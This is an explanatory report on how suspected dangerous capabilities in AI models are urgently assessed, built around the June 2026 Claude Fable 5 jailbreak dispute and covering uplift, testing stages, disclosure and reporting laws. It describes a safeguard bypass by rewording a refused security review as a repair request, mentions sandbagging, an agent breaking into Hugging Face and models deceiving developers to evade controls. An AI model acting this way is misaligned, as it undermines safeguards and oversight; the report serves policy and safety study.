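# Rapid assessment of suspected dangerous capabilities in AI models: organisation and staffing

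## What is a rapid assessment of a suspected dangerous capability?

A rapid assessment is an urgent investigation of whether an AI model has a suspected dangerous capability, such as the ability to carry out a serious cyberattack or give real help with a biological weapon. It usually starts when a researcher, a customer or a government tester reports that the model has done something alarming. A small group of specialists then has days or even hours to find out whether the report is right and how much it matters. Meanwhile, a company or a government has to decide whether to leave the model in use, change it or withdraw it.

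"Rapid assessment" describes a practice, and no single official procedure has that name. In June 2026 US officials heard that researchers had got around the protections on Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model. The officials had no established process for handling such a report, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. In August the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing advanced models, but it had not released the text by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders therefore have to infer the usual course of an assessment from proposals, company statements and a few known cases.

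In the UK, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, does the testing. Its US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations of AI models by May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It had that name during the Fable 5 review but has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a change that was still recent when ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) appeared in November. The unit chairs the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which draws experts from more than ten federal agencies, according to NIST's *U.S.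 AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. Independent evaluators are organisations outside government that test models they did not build. NIST (2026) lists two of them among CAISI's partners: METR, a nonprofit research group, and SecureBio, which works on biological risks.

### Capability, safeguards and uplift

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, calls a capability dangerous when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm. A lack of centrifuges and uranium keeps nearly everyone from enriching uranium, and a model that explains the process does not change that. But a model that writes a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) may remove the main obstacle between a criminal group and its target.

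A report of a dangerous capability raises three separate questions: what the model can do, whether its safeguards block the capability, and whether a real attacker would gain from it. People can easily mistake an answer to one for an answer to all three.

The capability question is about what the model can do at its best. Answering it takes elicitation, which means drawing out the model's best performance through prompts, tools, computing time or further training. For example, a model asked to multiply two very long numbers in a single reply may get the answer wrong because of how it was asked, then get it right when given a calculator and told to check its work. Testers of dangerous capabilities face the same problem with more at stake, and they also have to deal with refusals. When a model refuses to answer a question about pathogens, testers learn something about its safeguards but very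 little about its knowledge of biology. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists it as good practice to check whether a low score comes from real inability, refusal or "sandbagging", where a model deliberately underperforms. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* includes breaking safeguards among the methods of elicitation, and acknowledges that the institute was far from eliciting as much as a motivated attacker might.

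An answer to the capability question can be very narrow, as AISI's test results from December 2026 show. Two OpenAI models took control of a hardened, simulated company network in every run they completed, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). But AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching the network, and the institute did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. The results therefore don't show that any customer could now do the same, though someone who saw only the headline might well think so.

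Safeguards are the training, filters and access limits that a developer uses to stop users from obtaining harmful help. A jailbreak is a way of getting the model to give that help anyway. Suppose a bookshop's chatbot has instructions never to reveal how a novel ends, and a customer gets around them by asking for a letter in which the detective tells his sister how the case turned out. The jailbreak is narrow if it works only for that novel, and universal if the same wording gets the chatbot to reveal every ending in the shop and the staff discount code.

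Even a successful jailbreak may release nothing harmful. Developers use classifiers, smaller AI systems that check a conversation and block risky requests. Anthropic sets Fable 5's classifiers to also block many requests that are probably innocent, which Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls the safety margin. A user whose jailbreak unlocks only requests within this margin gets, for example, routine help in checking code for bugs.

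Uplift is how much better a person does at a harmful task with the model than with only their other resources. By analogy, if one novice baker gets a recipe book and another gets the same book plus a chatbot, the uplift is the difference in quality between their loaves. There may be no uplift for a professional baker, or for a novice whose book is good enough. Anthropic gives a hypothetical security example in which a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. If no other tool could find the flaw at that time, the model would have given attackers a great deal of uplift. Scanners now detect it, so the same finding would give them none.

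The result depends on what the model's help is compared with, and definitions differ. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* defines uplift as help beyond what the person already knows, whereas Anthropic counts only help beyond the tools and information an attacker can already get. A model that recites a good textbook scores well under FedScoop's definition but gets no credit under Anthropic's. Official practice is also unsettled, and NIST's draft document on evaluating uplift is open for comment until 22 February 2027. The choice of task matters as much as the comparison. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with an advanced model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. It also cites a laboratory trial with 153 participants, using models from mid-2025, that found no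 significant effect on completing the multi-stage practical work.

In the Fable 5 case, the three answers differed. The underlying model was exceptionally good at finding software flaws, and researchers at Amazon got past a safeguard, but weaker models already on the market could find the same flaws. That last finding comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in it.

### How it differs from planned testing

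Developers and governments also test models on a schedule, before release. This pre-deployment testing starts from a threat model, which is an account of how harm could occur, usually developed with specialists. It is meant to cover a whole field, such as biology or cyberattacks. The Frontier Model Forum describes three common methods. Testers may compare the new model with an older one they already consider safe. They may look for particular skills that experts regard as bottlenecks, such as coaching a novice through laboratory work. Or they may have people simulate a large part of an attack, some with the model and some without.

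Time is short in planned testing as well. AISI's early pilot had three tiers. Automated tests took a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. Closer manual testing, including tailored elicitation and some probing by experts, took one to two weeks. Full expert red-teaming, in which specialists attack the model in every way they can think of, could take several weeks, as could studies of human uplift. A worrying result in one tier triggered the next. AISI could design these tiers in advance because it knew roughly when models would arrive and what it wanted to learn about them.

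A rapid assessment tests a specific claim, set by someone other than the assessment team, that a particular model behaved in a certain way when approached in a certain way. The narrow question helps because the team can show that the behaviour is possible by reproducing it once. Failing to reproduce it in three days is much weaker evidence that it is impossible, since the team's prompts may be at fault and a short deadline leaves little time to find out.

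Access is often incomplete for both testers and developers. The testers may have only the public version of the model, while the developer may not have seen the evidence against it. When the US government restricted Fable 5 on 12 June, its letter gave no details of the security concern, and the evidence offered until then had been verbal, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*.

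Scheduled testing and rapid assessment also differ in the decisions they inform. Before release, a developer that wants more certainty can hold the model back, at a commercial cost. Once the model is in use, officials or executives who wait for more certainty must either leave a possible danger in place or cut off customers over something that may prove trivial. The distinction is not sharp, though. A scheduled test can produce a surprising result a week before launch, and from then on the work looks much like a rapid assessment.

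### The stages, from report to decision

A rapid assessment starts with a report, which is useful if someone new to the case could act on it. A good report gives the model version, the prompts and tools involved, the output and the people who already know. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, distinguishes the continuous exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers and governments from an incident report, which is a formal notification to a designated authority. A suspicion can surface through either channel, but it may be nobody's job to respond to one raised in the informal exchange. After the Fable 5 episode, Anthropic opened a public programme for security researchers to submit jailbreaks and said it was creating a team to monitor the main channels around the clock.

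Next, someone checks whether the claim is correct. CNAS proposes that officials reproduce the attack and variants of it, then try it on other companies' models. A quick comparison with an older model or a search engine is also useful at this stage. If either gives the same help, the case may need only a routine repair. The first check ends with a decision to close the matter, pass it to the developer as an ordinary fault, or escalate it.

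An escalated case needs a team that includes someone who knows the field of harm, someone skilled at elicitation and someone who knows the model, generally one of the developer's own engineers. Some members may need security clearance because, as AISI points out, detailed work on paths to harm often requires highly sensitive information about those paths and the people who might follow them. This stage produces a list of team members, a lead, a deadline and a written question. Teams in a hurry are likely to give the question too little care. It should be something they can test, such as "Does this technique give a novice anything that a free model does not?" Asking "Can anyone jailbreak this model?" is useless because the answer is probably yes for every current model.

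The access testers need depends on the question they are asking. To learn what the model can do, they need a version with its safeguards reduced or removed, which developers frequently supply to CAISI, according to NIST. To test the safeguards, they need the model as customers use it, with every filter running. Measuring uplift requires other models for comparison and, ideally, human participants. By the end of this stage, the team should have a working test set-up and a list of what it asked for and did not get.

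Testing then starts with the reported behaviour and extends to reworded prompts, harder targets and longer tasks. Automated tests can run alongside, though AISI warns against drawing strong claims from them in isolation. The resulting record of attempts should include the failures. One success in two hundred tries, picked out by an expert who could recognise the good answer, is a very different finding from a beginner succeeding on the first attempt.

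The team then uses its judgement to turn that record into a statement about risk. CSIS suggests that such a statement cover the harm, the actor and what that actor already has, the bottleneck that the model weakens, the human and physical obstacles that remain, and whether defenders could use the same capability. Anthropic's draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks runs from 0 to 4, and a jailbreak that adds nothing to an attacker's existing tools scores 0, however ingenious it is. The score therefore depends heavily on uplift, which is the hardest of the three questions to settle in a few days unless the team only compares one model with another. The team ends with a short written finding that includes its confidence in the finding and the points still unknown.

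In the last step, the testers brief the person who will choose a response, who may be a company executive, a minister or a senior official. CNAS lists responses ranging from patching the one jailbreak, through wider safeguard repairs and identity checks on users, to cutting off public access. Real cases do not always follow this order. With Fable 5, the restriction came first, and the government, Anthropic and Amazon spent the next two weeks reviewing the evidence.

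## How was Claude Fable 5 assessed in June 2026?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026 and withdrew both that Friday night. Both run on the same underlying model, but Fable 5, the version for the general public, has more safeguards. At launch, Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, a programme in which trusted organisations use the company's strongest models to find and fix software flaws.

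Few of the people who made that week's decisions have spoken about them publicly. Anthropic published two statements, reporters obtained the Commerce Department's letters, and a few officials and outside experts spoke under their own names. Nearly everything known about the phone calls comes from anonymous sources, who contradict one another on some of the most important points.

### Before the report

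The US government had already helped to test Fable 5's safeguards when the model went on sale. Anthropic said that US officials, AISI, private organisations and its own staff had spent thousands of hours in total trying to break them, and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. A source close to the company said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* that Anthropic had told the government several times that it would launch on 9 June and had heard no objection. Several sources in FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* said officials had made it clear that the launch would be the first test case for Executive Order 14409, which President Trump had signed a week earlier.

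Parts of the US government were nervous about Anthropic before Amazon did any testing. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, was pushing for emergency export controls before the launch. Officials had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to an earlier Mythos model. Anthropic then told them it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said that it had quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. The Pentagon had also clashed with Anthropic over military use of its models and labelled the company a supply chain risk.

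Then, on 11 June, the head of the NSA, General Joshua Rudd, briefed Senator Mark Warner. According to Warner, Rudd said that Mythos had broken into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours during an authorised exercise. TechSpot's *Anthropic Mythos AI reportedly cracked NSA classified systems* takes this from The Economist, so it is a third-hand report of one senator's memory of a conversation. The briefing concerned Mythos, which the public could not use, but it helps to explain why officials reacted so strongly to a claim that the public could reach Mythos through Fable 5.

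### Amazon's finding

The claim came from Amazon, which sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service and has invested at least $13 billion in the company. Amazon's researchers tested Fable 5's safeguards in the days after the launch. *'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that it is unclear why they ran the tests or exactly when they first contacted Anthropic.

The most detailed description of their work is Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, by the security company's founder, Katie Moussouris, who read their paper at Anthropic's request. She writes that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. They gave this code to Fable 5, Mythos and Opus, a less capable Anthropic model. Fable 5 refused to review it for security problems but complied when the researchers reworded the request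 as an ordinary repair job. They then took several manual steps to turn its answers into scripts for testing the repairs. Anthropic later confirmed that in one case the model also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw.

Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the finding, according to Herrera and Nolan. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it to White House officials on Thursday 11 June, during a call about something else. They encouraged him to take it to Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos because of the threat to the financial system. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day. Two sources familiar with Amazon say Jassy stressed that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every leading company's models, not just Anthropic's.

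At least five companies besides Amazon contacted senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning, according to Axios' sources. FOX Business reports that five other companies had found a workaround in Fable 5 themselves. Neither outlet names the companies or describes their evidence. Their reports would considerably support Amazon's finding if they had discovered the bypass independently, but not if they had only heard about it and were worried.

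### Friday 12 June

Accounts of Friday differ from the first call onwards. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early in the day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said the company was told in a call at 1 p.m. Eastern time to take down both models within 90 minutes because of a "national security threat", and was given no further details. A source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the government had given no earlier warning.

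The sources also disagree about what the government asked for. Herrera and Nolan write that Anthropic could either fix the jailbreak or remove the models. A source close to Anthropic told FOX Business that the government's first call asked only for Fable 5 to be taken down. The difference matters because Anthropic can hardly have refused to fix the jailbreak if nobody had asked it to. The accounts also differ on where Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was at the time. A senior official said Anthropic had described him as out of reach at a wellness retreat. The source close to Anthropic said there was no retreat and that executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

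Amodei spoke to Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, which draws on Politico's reporting. Anthropic argued that the bypass was simple and that other models could produce the same results, but the officials thought Amazon's findings were proof enough. Bessent told Amodei that he was making a bad decision, according to Politico's account in Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026).

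Lutnick then called Amodei at President Trump's direction and told him to expect a letter, a US official said in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived*. Anthropic received it at 5:21 p.m. and from then on needed a government licence to make either model available abroad or to any foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Under US export rules, releasing a controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Amodei called Lutnick back that night after realising that the models would have to go offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to the same official. By about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.

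Lutnick's written reason differed from the one officials were giving reporters. His letter cited a fear that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to the Reuters report in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He did not explain which military intelligence uses the models made possible, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* also connects the order with worries about China. The two reasons are compatible, since a safeguard bypass is more serious if a foreign intelligence service can use it. But fear of foreign access better explains why the order also covered Mythos 5, since Amazon's finding was about Fable 5's safeguards.

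It is still unclear what technical evidence Lutnick and Trump had when they acted. A US official told Axios that the government ran its own tests once it became clear the issue needed attention, but Axios gives no date, agency or result for the tests. The only named official to address the question is Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office. At a House hearing in July, he said the decision was based on "our evaluation of the risks" of distributing the model and not on a phone call, according to S&P Global (2026). When members of Congress asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he replied that assessment was the job of CAISI, another part of the department. His answer does not establish that CAISI had tried Amazon's technique before the letter went out.

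Roughly a day passed between Jassy's conversation with Bessent and the letter, which was enough time to reproduce a simple bypass and repeat the task on a few other models. Anthropic said on Friday evening that it had already made such a comparison, with models including OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

### The government's case and Anthropic's

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, made the government's case in a post on X on Saturday 13 June. He wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way past the barrier between Fable 5 and the unrestricted model. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*, he said that Amodei had refused to fix the fault or withdraw Fable 5, and that the administration had acted "reluctantly". Sacks wanted the restriction lifted once Anthropic had fixed the fault.

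On Friday night, Anthropic had accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair process based on technical facts. But it disputed that a narrow jailbreak justified recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users, and warned that the same standard would stop every company from releasing new models.

| Point in dispute | The administration | Anthropic | Type of evidence |
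|---|---|---|---|
| What the bypass unlocked | The full cyber abilities of the more advanced model | Routine defensive work that weaker models can also do | Administration: officials' account in FOX Business, without names. Anthropic: published statements |
| Whether Anthropic refused to act | Amodei refused to fix or withdraw Fable 5 | The company never refused to fix anything | Administration: Sacks, by name. Anthropic: an anonymous source |
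| When the warnings began | Officials spent hours on calls early on Friday | The government called at 1 p.m. with a 90-minute deadline | Anonymous sources on both sides |
| Why the government acted | Possible use by foreign military intelligence; an unrepaired jailbreak | A misunderstanding about a narrow jailbreak | Administration: Lutnick's letter; Sacks, by name. Anthropic: published statement |
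| What evidence the government had | Its own evaluation of the risks | It shared only verbal evidence, and its letter gave no specifics | Administration: Kessler, by name. Anthropic: published statement |

The disagreement about what the bypass unlocked is partly about definitions. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share a model, so anyone who gets past Fable 5's safeguards is literally using Mythos. Officials who heard that Amazon's researchers had "reached Mythos" might reasonably have been alarmed, but Anthropic was addressing how much uplift the bypass provided.

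Anthropic has the better evidence on that question. In its tests, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could identify the same flaws. All eight models it tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's weaker models, could reproduce the single demonstration of an exploit. In Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, said he thought the ability to write such demonstrations had alarmed the White House. He said that only the Mythos models could turn them into fully autonomous attacks, and that Amazon was not claiming to have made Fable 5 search something as large as the Linux kernel (the core of a widely used operating system) for every security flaw.

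The comparison has limits, though. Anthropic ran it, and its announcement does not give the number of attempts or the instructions each model received. The comparison also covers only the flaws in Amazon's report. Testing whether the same rewording could draw out harder work, of the kind that only Mythos can do, would require harder targets. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no such ability but does not describe a test on harder targets.

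Anthropic's account also changed a little. On 12 June it described a demonstration that had identified a few minor, previously known flaws, but it did not mention the exploit code that appears in its 30 June account. The list that Anthropic published after the model's return includes exploit development among the high-risk activities that Fable 5's classifiers are supposed to block. The safeguards had therefore missed something more serious than a request for debugging help, even if a much weaker model could have written the same code.

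### The outside reviewer

Moussouris appeared to be the only outside expert who had read Amazon's paper. She concluded that the researchers had made ordinary defensive requests and that the results did not justify an export control. Defenders need to find a flaw, repair it and test the repair, and she argued that a model unable to help with this would be worse at security work. She also thought the model's behaviour could not meaningfully be fixed.

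She was well qualified to judge. She had served on the federal Cyber Safety Review Board and sat on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which imposed the controls. She told The Atlantic that she was not taking money from Anthropic (quoted in Willison, 2026), but Anthropic had chosen her and given her the paper. She also had a long-standing view on the policy question, having spent years as a US technical expert negotiating to exempt defensive work from an international export control agreement.

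Her accounts of the research agree on what happened but differ in emphasis. On her blog, she wrote that asking for repairs "is not a guardrail bypass". In the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, she said the researchers "were trying to bypass the Fable guardrails" and that their output could be turned into demonstration exploits in several stages. The second account shows why Amazon might have considered the research worth reporting, since Fable 5 was supposed to refuse a certain kind of work and the researchers got it done anyway.

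According to Kahn, an unnamed source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that officials viewed her as a "radical Democrat" and that Anthropic's choice of her may have helped to bring on the controls. An endorsement of her analysis from Chris Krebs, a former cybersecurity official whom Trump had fired, did not help either. If the source is right, a technical review that could have calmed the dispute made it worse because Anthropic had picked the reviewer alone.

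### The security researchers' open letter

Stamos organised an open letter asking the administration to reverse the restrictions. It had more than 40 signatories by the evening of Sunday 14 June and nearly 150 two days later, when Axios published *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The signatories, who included security specialists at Nvidia, Adobe, Zoom and Google, argued that Mythos-class models are good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that GPT-5.5, other Claude models and Kimi could carry out similar reviews. They believed the order took the best tools away from defenders while attackers could still use all the others.

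The letter is good evidence of what working defenders thought about other models, which many of them used every day. But Moussouris acknowledged that her fellow signatories had not read Amazon's report, so the letter is weak evidence about the report.

Neither Axios nor Fortune reported a direct official reply. The closest to a substantive answer had come earlier, when an administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos. This did not address the signatories' main point, because the official was comparing the models' full capabilities, while the signatories were comparing what Amazon had got out of Fable 5 with what other models could do. Members of the House sent the Commerce Department their own questions on 18 June in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export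 controls* (2026). S&P Global reports that Kessler defended the decision at the July hearing, but does not report him discussing the comparison.

### The review, 13 to 30 June

Senior Anthropic engineers had arrived in Washington by Sunday 14 June. Axios reports that Commerce Department teams led the technical talks, and that the NSA, Cairncross, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and Sam Corcos, the Treasury's chief information officer, also took part. According to one source, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown could sit with government specialists and go line by line through how the models behave under stress. Brown also spoke to Lutnick and Cairncross several times over the first weekend.

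Herrera and Nolan report that this round of talks ended on Tuesday 16 June with the controls still in place. According to the press accounts they cite, officials were insisting on safeguards that nobody could bypass. Many AI security experts think no current model can meet that standard, and Anthropic had said at launch that it probably could not. By Thursday, Politico was reporting work on a deal that would include a joint method for judging when a jailbreak is dangerous. Anthropic later drafted its severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

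The technical review seems to have gone through at least two rounds. An anonymous US official told Axios that Anthropic came to Washington wanting to show it had already resolved the problem, but CAISI and the NSA judged its changes inadequate. The company made more changes, and agency heads then gave their approval one after another. This is the clearest account of the NSA's role in the review, but it relies on a single source, who did not say what was wrong with the first changes.

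Lutnick eased the controls on Mythos 5 first. On Friday 26 June, he removed the licence requirement for a list of named organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He kept the right to change the list at any time and left the controls on Fable 5 in place. Although Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, officials could manage the risk of foreign access to it by choosing its users, which they could not do with a product for the general public.

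The next day, the NSA and the Pentagon had still not approved Fable 5, although other agencies were satisfied, according to Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026). On Tuesday 30 June, the Commerce Department withdrew the controls on both models. Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* quotes Lutnick as saying that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Fable 5 began to return to users worldwide on 1 July, while Mythos 5 remained limited to approved US organisations. By then, OpenAI was limiting GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request.

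### What the review changed

The main technical result was a new classifier, which Anthropic trained in close cooperation with the government to catch the behaviour described in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, while CyberScoop reports 99.9%. Both figures are for one known technique, so they are weak evidence of how well the classifier would catch a rewording that nobody has reported yet.

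According to Anthropic, CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards, and its researchers agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This verdict comes from the company whose product was tested, and its announcement gives no attempt counts or success rates. The verdict is also hard to reconcile with the official's statement that CAISI had rejected Anthropic's first changes. Perhaps CAISI thought the safeguards were strong overall but the specific repair was too weak.

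Anthropic said the new classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how many more. When the classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the user gets a notice and Opus 4.8 handles the request instead. In Anthropic's comparison, Opus 4.8 could find the same flaws. The classifier may therefore have done more to stop Fable 5 from finding the flaws in Amazon's report than to stop attackers from finding them.

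Moussouris had predicted that any attempted fix would make the model less useful for defence. She was too pessimistic about whether Anthropic could block the technique, but the extra blocked requests bear out her warning. In a later post for Luta Security, she argued that models that limit themselves in this way are more dangerous than models with no guardrails. Anthropic's figures don't settle this much larger claim, because they don't measure how much defensive work the classifier prevents.

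Anthropic also promised the government closer cooperation. For models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, it will give designated agencies expanded early access to both the model and its safeguards, with company engineers working beside the government's evaluators. It will investigate significant jailbreaks quickly, notify the relevant agencies and share the new safeguards for independent testing. It also offered teams and computing power for joint research, and help writing a voluntary industry-wide standard. If the promise to notify agencies had been in place in June, officials might have heard about Amazon's finding from Anthropic, along with an assessment of it, before they heard it from Jassy.

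### Which failures were technical?

The original technical fault was minor. The safeguards caught a request for a security review but missed nearly the same request when it was phrased as a repair job. Anthropic had warned that such narrow jailbreaks would occur, and it eventually trained a classifier to block this one. Anthropic also couldn't tell foreign users from American ones, so an order about foreign nationals led to a worldwide shutdown. However, better identity checks might not have kept the model online if Lutnick wanted it offline.

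Poor communication did more damage. By Friday evening Anthropic had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis of the government's order, but officials had not put in writing which technique concerned them, what they thought it unlocked or what repair would satisfy them. If they had, the two sides could have started by comparing Fable 5 with other models and agreeing on what the comparison showed. Anthropic may have contributed to the problem by arguing that the finding was minor when officials wanted it fixed. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the controls would never have happened if the company had moved to repair the fault or pause access. Anthropic later repaired the fault while still maintaining that it was harmless, so it could have offered to do so on Friday without conceding much. The anonymous sources disagree about whether it made such an offer.

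The problem with Lutnick's authority was that he could restrict the models without first showing a technical finding to anyone outside his department. Kessler told Congress that such a letter does not need formal agreement from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary export licences, and that this one had no interagency review. The controls therefore came about a day after Jassy's call to Bessent. Removing them took another 18 days and the approval of several agency heads.

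The legal basis was also uncertain. Lutnick relied on rules about exporting technology, but users send Fable 5 questions and receive answers without obtaining the model itself. The Harvard Law Review essay describes it as a stretch to call that exchange an export. The company Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had tools to limit the distribution of their models if they did not follow the executive order, which sets up a voluntary framework.

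## When does a report justify urgent testing or temporary restrictions?

Officials who receive a report like Amazon's usually have to decide on limited evidence whether to start testing at once and whether to restrict the model during testing, because harm may occur before they have proof. Testing usually needs less justification, since it occupies a few specialists for a week, while a restriction affects every customer.

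### How a suspicion reaches the testers

The developer normally has the first chance to notice a dangerous capability because it has the model before anyone else. Outside evaluators and government testers often get access before release, and they can find jailbreaks quickly. CNAS reports that in April 2026 AISI took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. Anthropic disclosed in Fable 5's model card, the technical document that accompanied the model, that AISI had jailbroken it in single exchanges within hours and extended the technique to longer autonomous tasks within days. A report that someone has jailbroken a new model is therefore unsurprising, but it becomes urgent when it shows that the jailbreak gave access to a dangerous capability.

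Once a model is on sale, independent researchers and customers can test it too. Customers use it on real systems, so they may notice things that no planned test covers. Some of these outside testers have better contacts than others. Jassy could mention Amazon's finding on a call with the White House, whereas a graduate student with the same finding would probably have had to send an email and hope for a reply.

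Other suspicions start with an incident. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that in July 2026 an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for AI developers. An incident like this already shows that the model has the capability, so testers need to find out how easily it could happen again and whether other models would do the same.

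Newly released open-weight models are harder to restrict because anyone can download and run them, and a developer can't withdraw a model that thousands of people have already copied. Urgent testing is still useful, but mainly to warn the people who will have to defend against the model.

### The 2024 proposal for coordinated disclosure

Security researchers who find a software flaw often tell the vendor privately, so that it can fix the flaw before criminals learn of it. In *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, O’Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) proposed a similar system for AI capabilities that could cause serious harm, some of which are also useful for defence. They developed it through interviews with 66 experts.

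In their system, finders send evidence of a capability to a coordinator. The finders may be developers, hired evaluators, government testers or independent researchers. The coordinator, ideally a government office, sorts the reports and passes the serious ones to defenders. A defender is anyone who can reduce the harm, such as the agency responsible for a power grid, a company that makes DNA to order, or the model's own developer.

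In one scenario, a developer discovers partway through training that its model can find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. The developer tells the coordinator, who alerts the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CISA verifies the result and takes it to the National Security Council, while the developer tightens security around the model. Federal agencies then use the model to find the flaws and get them patched. A year later, a hostile state builds a similar model and attacks, but achieves very little.

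This is the easy case, because a cooperative developer found the capability and nobody outside the company has the model. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that defenders gain time only if attackers don't know about the capability or can't get a model that has it. Attackers can get an open-weight model on the day it is released, and they soon learn about a capability once it has been demonstrated publicly.

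They also found that people who discover a dangerous capability have good reasons not to report it. Companies worry that an agency will leak their trade secrets. A researcher who gets a model to reveal nuclear secrets may commit a crime by receiving them, and making an illegal drug to check a model's recipe is more clearly a crime. Researchers who can't find a reporting channel they trust may publish instead, which informs attackers as well. And if a hired evaluator and a developer disagree about how serious a finding is, nobody has the job of settling it.

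In *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems* (Ee, Kraprayoon and colleagues, 2024), several of the same researchers had already recommended that developers write plans for responding to dangerous capabilities, set the thresholds that trigger them, and share the plans with government agencies. They also advised rehearsing the plans regularly, particularly those that involve several organisations.

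Governments and companies have since adopted parts of the proposal. Anthropic now takes jailbreak reports from outside researchers, and California, New York and the EU have passed laws with reporting deadlines. The United States still doesn't have the proposed federal coordinator. The Commerce Department did receive mandatory reports on some models in 2024 under an order by President Biden, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. In June 2026 CNAS was still recommending that the government set up a central place to receive jailbreak reports.

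### Duties to report and powers to test

California and New York require companies to report to the authorities. The EU does too, and it also gives the authorities the power to obtain a model and test it themselves.

| Law | What a developer must report | Deadline | Can the authority test the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No |
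| New York RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | The same kinds of incident | 72 hours after concluding, or having good reason to believe, that one has occurred; 24 hours if the risk is imminent | No |
| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | A serious incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | Yes, since 2 August 2026 |

The two state laws would miss most of the suspicions that lead to a rapid assessment. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), which reproduces the statute, lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require actual harm, such as a catastrophe or a loss of control that injures someone. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer, outside a test, to get around controls in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. A catastrophe means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. Amazon's finding about Fable 5 would not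 have qualified, and neither would a developer's discovery that its unreleased model could help make a biological weapon, if nobody had yet used it.

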